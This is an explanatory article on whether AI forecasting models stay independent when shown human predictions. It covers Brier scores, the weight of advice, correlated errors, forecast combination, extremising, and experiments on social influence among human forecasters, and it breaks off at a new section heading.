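# Keeping AI forecasters independent when they are shown human predictions

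## What is an independent forecast?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events by weighing news, past cases and other loose evidence, rather than the table of data a statistical model would need. For decades, only people did this. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too, and their operators often give them a human forecast of the same event before they answer. The human forecast may improve the model's answer, but it may also lead the model to nearly copy it, which is of little use to anyone who wanted a second opinion. Whether the model's forecast still counts as independent depends on what "independent" means, and forecasters use the word in at least three ways.

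A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a clearly defined event will happen, such as oil passing a certain price by a certain date. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since a forecaster who says 70% expects the event not to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions, usually with the score that Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Its modern form for yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

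Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to report anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100% would give 0.30, and reporting 50% would give 0.25. No other report would give her a better expected score than 0.21. The score therefore encourages her to report her belief honestly, but it gives her no reason to avoid borrowing that belief from someone better informed.

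### Human forecasts

A human forecast is any probability that people produce, and the main kinds differ in how they combine many opinions into one number. The simplest is the crowd median, the middle value when the individual probabilities are sorted, which a few extreme answers barely change. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.145 for the median of a public survey and 0.159 for the mean of the same answers.

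Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record over many questions. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock's earlier research had found subject specialists barely better than chance. On the same 498 questions, the superforecaster median scored 0.111, with an average of eight superforecasters per question compared with 49 members of the public.

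Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes a community prediction for each question, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus says this prediction is often more accurate than any individual's forecast because each user brings separate information and separate biases, and the biases tend to cancel, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

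In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents is read as a probability of about 30%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that the price equals the traders' mean belief exactly under one standard assumption about how traders handle risk, provided that wealth is unrelated to belief. Under other plausible assumptions the price stays close to the mean belief, with the largest gaps near 0 and $1. If wealth and belief are related, richer traders' beliefs count for more. In their example from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while polls suggested that 62% of the public thought him the likelier winner. These figures do not conflict, because the share of people who think a candidate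 is likelier to win is not the probability that he will win.

### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a scaffold, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that guides the model through a long research process. The system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater is a fairly typical design. Several agents, each a separate run of a language model, research the same question. Each agent chooses its own searches, uses the results to guide further searches, and finishes with a written argument and a probability. Single runs are unstable, since one may miss a key article and another may use the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). A supervisor agent then reads all the arguments, runs further searches to settle disagreements, and produces one combined forecast.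 A final statistical correction moves that forecast away from 50%, because language models give probabilities that are too cautious, such as 60% where the evidence may warrant 85%.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 the best AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, although the superforecasters' answers dated from 2024. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a later contest on Metaculus, but the margin was not statistically significant.

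### Three meanings of independence

Calling a forecast independent can mean that whoever made it had not seen the other forecasts. An observer can check this before the outcome is known by looking at the record of what went into the prompt and what the searches returned. A model that searches the web may find the market price by itself, so Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

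A statistician instead asks whether the two forecasters' errors tend to go in the same direction on the same questions, which can be checked only once the outcomes are known. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models the two ideas separately. It uses a network to show who sees whose forecast before reporting to a decision-maker, and a table to show how strongly the experts' original errors are correlated because they share sources or methods. Removing every link from the network does not change the table.

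Suppose twenty regions hold elections, and the only polls available overstate one party's support everywhere. A human crowd reads the polls and gives that party's candidates about a 70% chance of winning the close races. A language model that has seen no human forecast reads the same polls and gives them 72%. Most of these candidates lose. The model's forecasts were blind, but its errors match the crowd's in almost every race because both relied on the same polls. This problem can be worse among the agents inside a single AI forecaster, which may work without contact but still run on the same underlying model.

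In the remaining sense, a forecast is independent if it holds information that the others lack. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters must give the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of the drawn coin, which comes up heads, and each correctly answers 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. Both forecasters answer 2/3 in either case, so it is impossible to tell from their forecasts alone whether the second forecaster has new information.

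The coin also shows why forecasters with separate information can still have correlated errors. Suppose the forecasters always watch different flips, and repeat the game many times. When the coin is two-headed, both say 2/3 and are too low by 1/3. When it is fair, each is either too high by 2/3 (after heads) or exactly right (after tails). Across all cases, their errors have a correlation of 2/3, because both are predicting the same outcome, and an outcome that surprises one tends to surprise the other. If they had watched the same flip, the correlation would have been 1. The important measure is therefore how far the correlation falls below 1, since a correlation above zero does not prove that one forecaster copied the other or that the second is redundant.

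Now suppose the second forecaster is a model that is given the crowd's answer, 2/3, before its own separate flip. If the flip is heads, the model should forecast 4/5. If it is tails, the coin cannot be two-headed and the model should forecast 0. Its forecast is no longer independent in procedure, but it uses a flip that the crowd never saw. Real cases exist, though they may be less tidy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board for a tournament question. A model that had read those documents would have had information to add even with the human forecast in its prompt.

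### Blind forecasts, exposed forecasts and w

A blind forecast is the one a model gives before it has seen any human forecast on the question. An exposed forecast is the one it gives afterwards. The weight on the human forecast, written w, is the share of the distance from the blind forecast to the human forecast that the model has covered:

w = (exposed − blind) / (human − blind)

Suppose a model's blind forecast is 60%, the human forecast is 30%, and the model's exposed forecast is 42%. The model moved 18 of the 30 points toward the human forecast, so w = (42 − 60) / (30 − 60) = 0.6. If the model had kept its blind forecast, w would be 0, and if it had copied the human forecast, w would be 1.

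Psychologists who study advice-taking have long called this quantity the weight of advice. As Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out, the formula treats the final judgement as a weighted average of the advice and the initial judgement, which here is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%. They put the average weight for humans at usually 0.2 to 0.3, so people mostly stay near their first answer. In their model, people sometimes decline the advice, sometimes adopt it fully, and otherwise compromise. An average w of 0.5 could therefore come from a forecaster who always goes halfway, or from one who copies the human number half the time and ignores it the other half. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants independent information from the forecasts.

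The ratio causes problems in a few cases. If the blind and human forecasts are the same, the denominator is zero and w is undefined. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats such answers as missing. If the two forecasts are nearly the same, a one-point change can move w from 0 to 1. The exposed forecast can also overshoot the human one, giving a w above 1, or move away from it, giving a w below 0. The same study set such values to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, which is common practice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances instead, which hides the direction of movement. For example, a model that went from 60% to 69% after seeing a human forecast of 30% would get a w of 0.3 instead of the signed formula's −0.3. The signed version seems safer for language models, particularly because their forecasts vary from run to run even without advice. Some of the movement on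 a single question may be that variation, so estimating w requires repeated runs or many questions.

The value of w also doesn't show why the forecast moved. A model may have anchored on a number, deferred to its source, or learned something from it, and any of these can produce a w of 0.6.

### The best answer and the best input

Someone who will read only one forecast wants the most accurate number available, and should usually be glad if the model has taken a good human forecast into account. Copying can be hard to beat. In a discussion under *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, Metaculus staff conceded that a user who always copied the community prediction would earn a high accuracy score. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters on ForecastBench that had done worse than the market price they were given. Each would have scored better by repeating the price,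 but that would have added nothing for anyone who already had it.

Someone who plans to combine the model's forecast with the human one needs the model to contribute what the human forecast lacks. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it does. On a set of 1,610 market questions, the system of Alur and colleagues scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better), yet a combination of the two beat the market alone. By contrast, *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that any number of perfectly correlated experts are worth no more than one.

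The numbers used for w show how the two purposes conflict. An analyst who wants to give the model and the crowd equal weight averages the blind 60% with the human 30% and gets 45%. If she has only the exposed forecast, she averages 42% with 30% and gets 36%. The human forecast then has 80% of the weight instead of half, because she gives it 0.5 directly and another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through the model. The result may be the better forecast if the crowd is much more reliable than the model. But the model's response to the human forecast determined the weighting, and she cannot undo it without the blind forecast or a trustworthy estimate of w. If she knows w, she can recover the blind forecast as (42 − 0.6 × 30) / 0.4 = 60, unless w is 1, because the exposed forecast is then identical to the human one.

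Blind forecasts do not always produce better averages than exposed ones. In the coin example, when two separate flips both come up heads, the blind forecasts are both 2/3, so their average is also 2/3, which is too low. The exposed forecast of 4/5 is already correct, and averaging it with the crowd's 2/3 lowers it to about 73%, which is still closer to 4/5 than the blind average. But an analyst who has both blind forecasts, and knows that they rest on different flips, can do better than averaging them and work out 4/5 herself.

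## Why does averaging forecasts depend on independent errors?

Averaging forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel. If one forecaster is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average is right. If both are ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high, and adding a third forecaster with the same error doesn't change it. The correlation between forecasters' errors measures how much cancelling to expect.

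### How many independent forecasters is a crowd worth?

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same thing. Each is right on average, each has an error variance (mean squared error) of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which one forecaster's error multiplies another's, each worth rs² on average. Dividing by n² gives

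variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Suppose n forecasters' errors each have variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r. If r is 0, the error variance of the average forecast is s²/n, so averaging ten forecasts cuts it by 90% compared with a single forecast. If r is 1, averaging leaves the variance at s². When r is between 0 and 1, the variance falls towards rs² as n grows, but never below it.

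Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of forecasters, meaning how many independent ones would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation between forecasters' errors is r = 0.2, ten forecasters are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. Adding more forecasters cannot raise this above 1/r, which is 5. When r = 0.8, two forecasters are worth 1.11 independent ones, ten are worth 1.22, and the limit is 1.25. Two forecasters with r = 0.2 are worth 1.67, which is more than any number with r = 0.8. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them "remarkably low".

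Negatively correlated errors would be even better than uncorrelated ones, because they would tend to offset each other. But Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. The formula also assumes that the forecasters share no bias. In a more general version, Page adds the square of the average bias to the crowd's expected error, and averaging does not reduce that term.

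### Accuracy and disagreement

Another way to see the value of separate errors is through disagreement. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, describes an exact relationship that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

The crowd error is the squared error of the average forecast, and diversity is the variance of the individual forecasts around that average. Suppose three forecasters give an event a 30%, 60% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, so the crowd error is 0.16. The diversity is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06, and subtracting it from the average individual error of 0.22 gives the crowd error of 0.16.

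Page's example uses seven analysts who predicted the first 12 picks in the 2005 NFL draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so their combined prediction had a squared error of 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single analyst.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability. The arithmetic is right, but we can't increase diversity while keeping everything else the same. If the forecaster who said 60% had said 0% instead, diversity would have risen from 0.06 to 0.14, but the crowd error would also have risen, from 0.16 to 0.36. More disagreement helps only when it increases diversity by more than it increases the average individual error.

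The same trade-off applies when a model sees a human forecast. In the earlier example, a 30% human forecast, a 60% blind forecast and a w of 0.6 give an exposed forecast of 42%. The gap between the human and the model shrinks from 30 points to 12, and the diversity of the pair falls from 0.0225 to 0.0036. If the event does not happen, the average individual error falls from 0.225 to 0.133, which is far more than the drop in diversity, so exposure improves the pair's average. If the event happens, the average individual error rises from 0.325 to 0.413, so exposure worsens the pair's average through both higher individual error and lower diversity. Whether exposure helps over many questions depends on how good the human forecast is compared with the model's.

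### How much weight should the model get?

A simple average gives the model and the crowd equal weight, which is rarely ideal if one is more accurate. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969, as *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, recounts. Let k be the weight on the model and 1 − k the weight on the crowd. If neither forecast is biased, the error variance of the aggregate is

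k² × model variance + (1 − k)² × crowd variance + 2k(1 − k) × covariance

where the covariance is r times the two standard deviations. This is a U-shaped curve in k. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

k = (crowd variance − covariance) / (crowd variance + model variance − 2 × covariance)

Suppose the crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the model's 0.15, so the variances are 0.01 and 0.0225. The error variance of the averaged forecast then depends on r, the correlation between the crowd's errors and the model's.

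| Error correlation | Best weight on the model | Error variance with the best weight, compared with the crowd alone | Error variance with equal weights, compared with the crowd alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% lower | 19% lower |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 16% lower | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4% lower | 19% higher |
| 2/3 | 0 | the same | 31% higher |

Adding a model that is clearly worse than the crowd can cut the error variance by almost a third if the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the benefit nearly disappears, and a simple average is less accurate than the crowd alone.

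The best weight on the model reaches zero at r = 2/3 because that is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.10/0.15. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues note in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weights both lie between 0 and 1 only when the correlation is below this ratio. Above it, the less accurate forecast gets a negative weight. At r = 0.8, the best weight on the model is −0.24, which would cut the error variance by about 5%. The reasoning is that such a model makes the same errors as the crowd, only larger, so if its forecast is higher than the crowd's, the crowd's is probably too high as well. This is logically sound, but I expect few analysts would trust their estimate of r enough to give a negative weight to a forecaster they had chosen to consult.

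The formula also shows why adding a poor forecaster to a crowd can help more than adding a good one. Suppose the crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.8 with the crowd's, the best weight on it is 0.08, which cuts the error variance by 0.3%. If another model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 but a correlation of only 0.1, the best weight is 0.17, which cuts the variance by 14%.

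The standard deviations above measure distance from an ideal forecast, the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. Nobody can observe that forecast, so researchers measure errors against the yes-or-no outcome. Every forecaster's error then also includes the gap between the ideal forecast and the outcome, as it did in the coin game. Suppose this shared gap adds 0.10 to everyone's Brier score. The crowd now scores 0.110 and the model 0.1225, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.93. The best weight on the model is still 0.14, because the gap adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, and these additions cancel out of the formula. A high correlation between errors on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is redundant. The benefit of combining the forecasts does look smaller on this scale, since the best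 combination scores 0.1096 and the crowd alone scores 0.110.

Such small gains are easy to lose because analysts have to estimate the weights from past forecasts. Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages beat combinations with estimated "optimal" weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) traces this finding to Stock and Watson, who named it the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain it by treating the estimated weight as a source of error. If the estimate is unrelated to the forecasts, it increases the combined forecast's variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses the clearest case, in which equal weights are the best ones and estimating them can only add noise.

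In the example with r = 0.5, the model's weight is 0.14, and a standard error of the same size is enough to cancel the benefit of including the model. A regression on about 300 resolved questions, with yes-or-no outcomes as noisy as those above, would leave roughly that much uncertainty. An analyst with fewer questions may do better to choose a round number in advance, such as a quarter for the model, than to fit a weight.

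### Counting the crowd twice

All these weights apply to blind forecasts. If the model has seen the crowd's forecast and given it a weight of w, part of any weight on the model goes to the crowd. An analyst who gives this exposed forecast a weight of a gives the model's own judgement only a(1 − w), which is why the equal average in the earlier example gave that judgement a weight of only 0.2.

Double counting does the most harm when the model is more accurate than the people whose forecast it saw. With the standard deviations in the table and uncorrelated errors, the crowd is more accurate, so its forecast should get more than half the weight. Double counting helps in this case: a weight of 0.2 on the model cuts the error variance by 27%, compared with 19% for an equal average of the blind forecasts. If the standard deviations are swapped, the model's judgement should get a weight of 0.69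 but still gets only 0.2, and the error variance is 82% higher than with an equal average of the blind forecasts.

Adding more models does not reduce the human forecast's share of the average. If ten models see the same human forecast and each has a w of 0.6, that forecast makes up 60% of their average, the same share as with one model or a thousand. *Combining Combined Forecasts* analyses a similar "star" arrangement, in which one central expert exchanges forecasts with all the others, who do not communicate with each other. Each expert reports the average of the forecasts they have seen, including their own, and a decision-maker who does not know about the exchange averages the reports. With 100 equally good experts and an original error correlation of 0.2, averaging the reports gives a variance 91% higher than averaging the original forecasts would. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance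 is only 6% higher, because the experts had little separate information to lose. Past 15 experts, consulting more of them makes the average slightly worse.

Communication is harmless in this model if everyone sees the same number of forecasts. Each original forecast then has the same total influence, and the average of the reports is as accurate as the average of the originals. The average becomes less accurate when one forecast has more influence than the rest, as usually happens when AI models see a human forecast but the humans never see the models' forecasts.

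An analyst who knows w can undo the double counting by recovering the blind forecast as (exposed − w × human) / (1 − w). This works less well as w rises, because dividing by 1 − w magnifies any noise in the exposed forecast. If the exposed forecast varies by 3 points from run to run, the recovered one varies by 7.5 points when w is 0.6 and by 30 points when w is 0.9. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation, but getting it back down to 3 points takes about 6 runs when w is 0.6 and 100 when w is 0.9.

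A wrong value of w also distorts the estimate of the blind forecast. In the example, the true blind forecast is 60%, but an analyst who thinks w is 0.5 will calculate 54%, and one who thinks it is 0.7 will calculate 70%. An average w is particularly misleading for a model that copies the human forecast half the time and ignores it the other half. Using the average of 0.5 gives a blind forecast of 30% when the model has copied and 90% when it has not, each 30 points off.

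### Extremising

Averages are also too cautious when forecasters hold separate evidence. In the earlier coin example, two forecasters had each seen a different flip land heads, and both said 2/3. Any weighted average of their forecasts is also 2/3, but the right answer given both flips is 4/5. Forecasters deal with this by extremising, which means pushing an aggregate away from 50%.

This is easiest to see with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds that the coin is two-headed start at 1 to 1. A head is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each forecaster doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. Two separate heads double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 2/3, which reflects only one flip even though the group has seen two.

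Over many games with this coin, one forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.167. The simple average of two forecasters who watch separate flips scores 0.139, and the average of an unlimited number of them would score 0.111. But someone who correctly combined the evidence from just two flips would score 0.100. The ceiling of 1/r on the effective number of forecasters therefore applies to averaging, and better methods of combining forecasts can sometimes exceed it.

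*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives this individual ignorance as one reason average forecasts are too close to 50%. The other is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. A forecaster who should say 97% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only three points, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this pull but does not correct for individual ignorance.

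Pushing an average forecast away from 50% can be a mistake when the event is rare. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure extremity from the base rate instead, because the average counts that shared starting point once for each forecaster. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both give a 30% chance of rain. Each forecaster's evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice gives a 62% chance of rain, whereas pushing the average away from 50% would move it below 30%.

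How far to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both had watched the same flip of the coin, moving from 2/3 to 4/5 would count one head twice. Satopää and colleagues give a formula for n forecasters who each have the same amount of information and share a fraction λ of it with each other forecaster. On their scale, the typical amount of extremising needed is n / (1 + (n − 1)λ) multiplied by a second term, and both shrink to 1 as the overlap becomes complete. The first term is the effective number of forecasters again, with overlap in place of error correlation. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that when forecasters share evidence, it can even be right to move the aggregate back towards the base rate.

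Even when two forecasts rest on entirely separate evidence, the right way to combine them depends on what kind of evidence it is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a similar example in which forecasters predict the next flip of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After seeing one head, a forecaster again says 2/3, but here two separate heads justify only 3/4.

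*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* shows how much the best aggregate forecast can depend on the correlation between experts. In one example, two slightly overconfident experts give chances of 70% and 80% to an event with even prior odds. If their forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 among events with the same outcome, the best aggregate is 76%. If the correlation is zero, it is 88%, higher than either expert's forecast. The paper also tests several methods on ten simulated experts. The method that assumes independence did as well as any when the experts were independent, but its scores fell sharply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. Simple averaging did badly at low correlations but matched the best method by the time the correlation reached 0.5.

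Showing a model the crowd's forecast makes overshooting more likely. In the coin game, a model that sees the crowd's 2/3 and then a separate head should forecast 4/5, or 80%. An analyst who believes the two forecasts rest on separate evidence will multiply odds of 2 and 4 to get 8 to 1, or 89%, when the right answer is still 80%. She has counted the crowd's flip twice. Averaging would also count it twice, but multiplying the odds makes her overconfident. If the model had seen no flip of its own and had copied the crowd, she would have counted one head as two.

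Blind forecasts can also share evidence, and it is hard to tell how much. One indirect approach, used in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, is to ask respondents for their own judgement and their estimate of everyone else's average judgement. The second answer helps an analyst separate what a respondent thinks is common knowledge from what she alone knows, and so weight the two better.

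### Is correlation really such a problem?

One objection is that crowds do well despite correlated errors. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgements has a lower expected squared error than a member drawn at random. They found that crowds meet this definition under a wide range of conditions, including when their members' judgements are biased and correlated. They also reanalysed a sports betting study in which the experimenters had deliberately made people's predictions more biased, and found that the crowd still beat its members, though it was not especially accurate.

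This is a good reason to average when nobody knows which forecaster is better. It is a weaker reason to add a model to a crowd that is already good, because the alternative is then to use the crowd's forecast, not to pick one of the two at random. In the table's example with a correlation of 0.5, the equal average has an error variance of 0.0119, compared with 0.0163 for choosing between the model and the crowd by coin toss. The pair is therefore wise by this definition, but the crowd alone has an error variance of 0.0100. Davis-Stober and colleagues allow for unequal chances of picking each member and show that some set of weights always makes a group wise. At a correlation of 2/3, however, those weights give the model zero weight.

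Their results otherwise support the case for independence. A crowd is wisest when its members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, and adding a less skilled member who thinks differently can help more than adding a more skilled one who does not. They also note that letting people see each other's predictions can increase the correlation and make the crowd worse.

A more serious objection is that if a model's w equals the best weight on the crowd, its exposed forecast is already the best aggregate and needs no further averaging. With the standard deviations in the table and uncorrelated errors, that w is 0.69. Averaging the exposed forecast with the crowd again would lower the cut in error variance from 31% to 23%. At a correlation of 2/3, the ideal w is 1, which means the model should copy the crowd exactly.

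A model could in principle do better than any fixed formula, because it can change w from question to question. It might stay near its own forecast when it has found a document that the crowd probably missed, and move most of the way to the crowd's when it has found only news the crowd probably knew. It can also go beyond both forecasts when separate evidence points in the same direction, as with the two heads.

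But this requires the model to estimate its own accuracy, the crowd's accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Analysts struggle to estimate these quantities even from hundreds of resolved questions. The exposed forecast does not show whether the model got them right. A forecast of 42% could be an excellent compromise between 60% and 30%, or it could be the model's blind forecast, unchanged by the human one. Anyone who wants to tell these apart, or to try a different weight later, also needs the blind forecast.

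## What happens when human forecasters see one another's forecasts?

In experiments by psychologists and economists, people who see others' estimates usually become more accurate individually. The effect on the group's combined estimate differs between experiments.

### Agreement without accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times, earning money for every answer within 40% of the truth and more for closer ones. On two questions, they saw nothing about the others' answers between rounds. On two more, they saw the group's average after each round, and on the other two they saw everyone's estimates.

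When students could see others' estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range. When 12 estimates are ranked, the truth ideally lies between the sixth and seventh. In groups that shared estimates, an observer had to go about one place further out on each side to enclose the truth. The students nevertheless became more confident. Anyone who consulted such a group afterwards might have trusted its close agreement too much.

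"Undermine" is still a strong word for these results. By Page's theorem, if a crowd's diversity falls while its error stays the same, its average member must have become more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that a later reanalysis of the same data confirmed this. In a separate experiment with groups of six, *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* found that the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after people first saw others' answers, and only to 9.8 after a second look.

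The choice of which average to show also affected the Zurich result. Lorenz and colleagues showed the groups the ordinary mean of their answers but judged them by the geometric mean, which huge guesses affect less. On the murder question, where the true number was 198, a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean of the first answers up to 838, while the geometric mean was 174. The geometric mean started too low on all six questions, so showing the inflated average tended to pull it up towards the truth, and the collective error fell slightly.

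### Who influences whom

Becker ran a larger experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in which 1,360 people online estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants gave an answer, then twice saw the average answer of their neighbours in a network and revised their own. Everyone in the decentralised networks of 40 people had the same number of neighbours, while a randomly chosen participant in each centralised network had many more than the rest. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

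In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and the error of its median by 12%. The control groups' means and medians did not change significantly.

When people revise their guesses towards the group's average, that average improves only if the more accurate people move less. If everyone moves the same share of the way, the average stays where it was. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, then see the average of 130. If the person at 100 moves 20% of the way towards it and the person at 160 moves 60%, their new guesses are 106, 130 and 142, and the average falls to 126. Becker found this pattern in the data. The size of people's revisions had a correlation of 0.41 with their initial error, and 0.25 after allowing for inaccurate people also starting further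 from their neighbours.

Estimates in the centralised networks converged just as much, but whether the group's mean improved depended largely on who happened to be at the centre. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

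Centralisation is probably not the whole explanation. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the group's first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a model that reproduces the Zurich results to argue that whether influence helps or harms in general is an "ill-defined" question, because the answer depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that if most people start out wrong in the same direction, sharing estimates can cluster them more tightly around the wrong value.

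### Taking advice

Psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment to study how one person responds to another's estimate. The "judge" gives an estimate, sees an estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer. These are the three numbers needed to calculate w. Researchers later used the same design on language models.

Studies usually find that people who receive advice ("judges") give it too little weight. Himmelstein and Budescu put the typical weight on advice, w, at 0.2 to 0.3, but the best weight is 0.5 if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. A common explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's.

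Underweighting advice reduces accuracy only a little when the advice comes from one person. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, giving the advice a weight of 0.25 cuts the judge's error variance by 37.5%, compared with 50% at the best weight. The loss is much larger when the advice is the average of ten equally accurate people with uncorrelated errors. The best weight is then 0.91, which cuts the variance by 91%, while a weight of 0.25 cuts it by only 43%. But underweighting helps an analyst who will later average many people's answers, because those answers still contain most of what each person separately knew.

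### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users could originally see the average of the site's forecasts before entering their own. For 54% of about 2,100 earnings announcements, the individual forecasts of users who had viewed the page showing this average had a lower average error than those of users who had not. But when each group's forecasts were averaged, the average from users who had not viewed the page was more accurate 59% of the time.

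Users with little to add may be the most likely to look at others' forecasts, so Da and Huang also ran a randomised experiment. They hid other users' forecasts, but not Wall Street's consensus, from randomly chosen users. They then matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. The average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, which is moderate evidence.

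A pilot on 13 companies came closer to a judge-advisor experiment, since users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as they had seen the consensus. The blind average was more accurate than the revised average for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. However, most of the ten differences in its favor were tiny, with a median of about a fifth of a cent per share. The revised average was almost three cents more accurate for Gilead, a drug company, which nearly cancelled all ten. Over the 13 companies, the two averages had almost exactly the same mean absolute error.

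The revised forecasts had moved about 53% of the way to the consensus, a w of about 0.53 compared with the usual 0.2 to 0.3. This figure probably covers only the users who chose to revise, because it is based on 104 forecasts, while the blind averages contain 508. If everyone else left their forecasts unchanged, the average w was roughly 0.1.

The results convinced Estimize to start hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Over the next year, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's in 64% of cases, up from 57% before the experiments. The improvement was largest for companies with ten or fewer forecasts, where the rate rose from 55% to 64%. For companies with more than 30, it rose from 62% to 67%, which could be due to chance. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes to the site could also explain some or all of the improvement.

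### Information cascades

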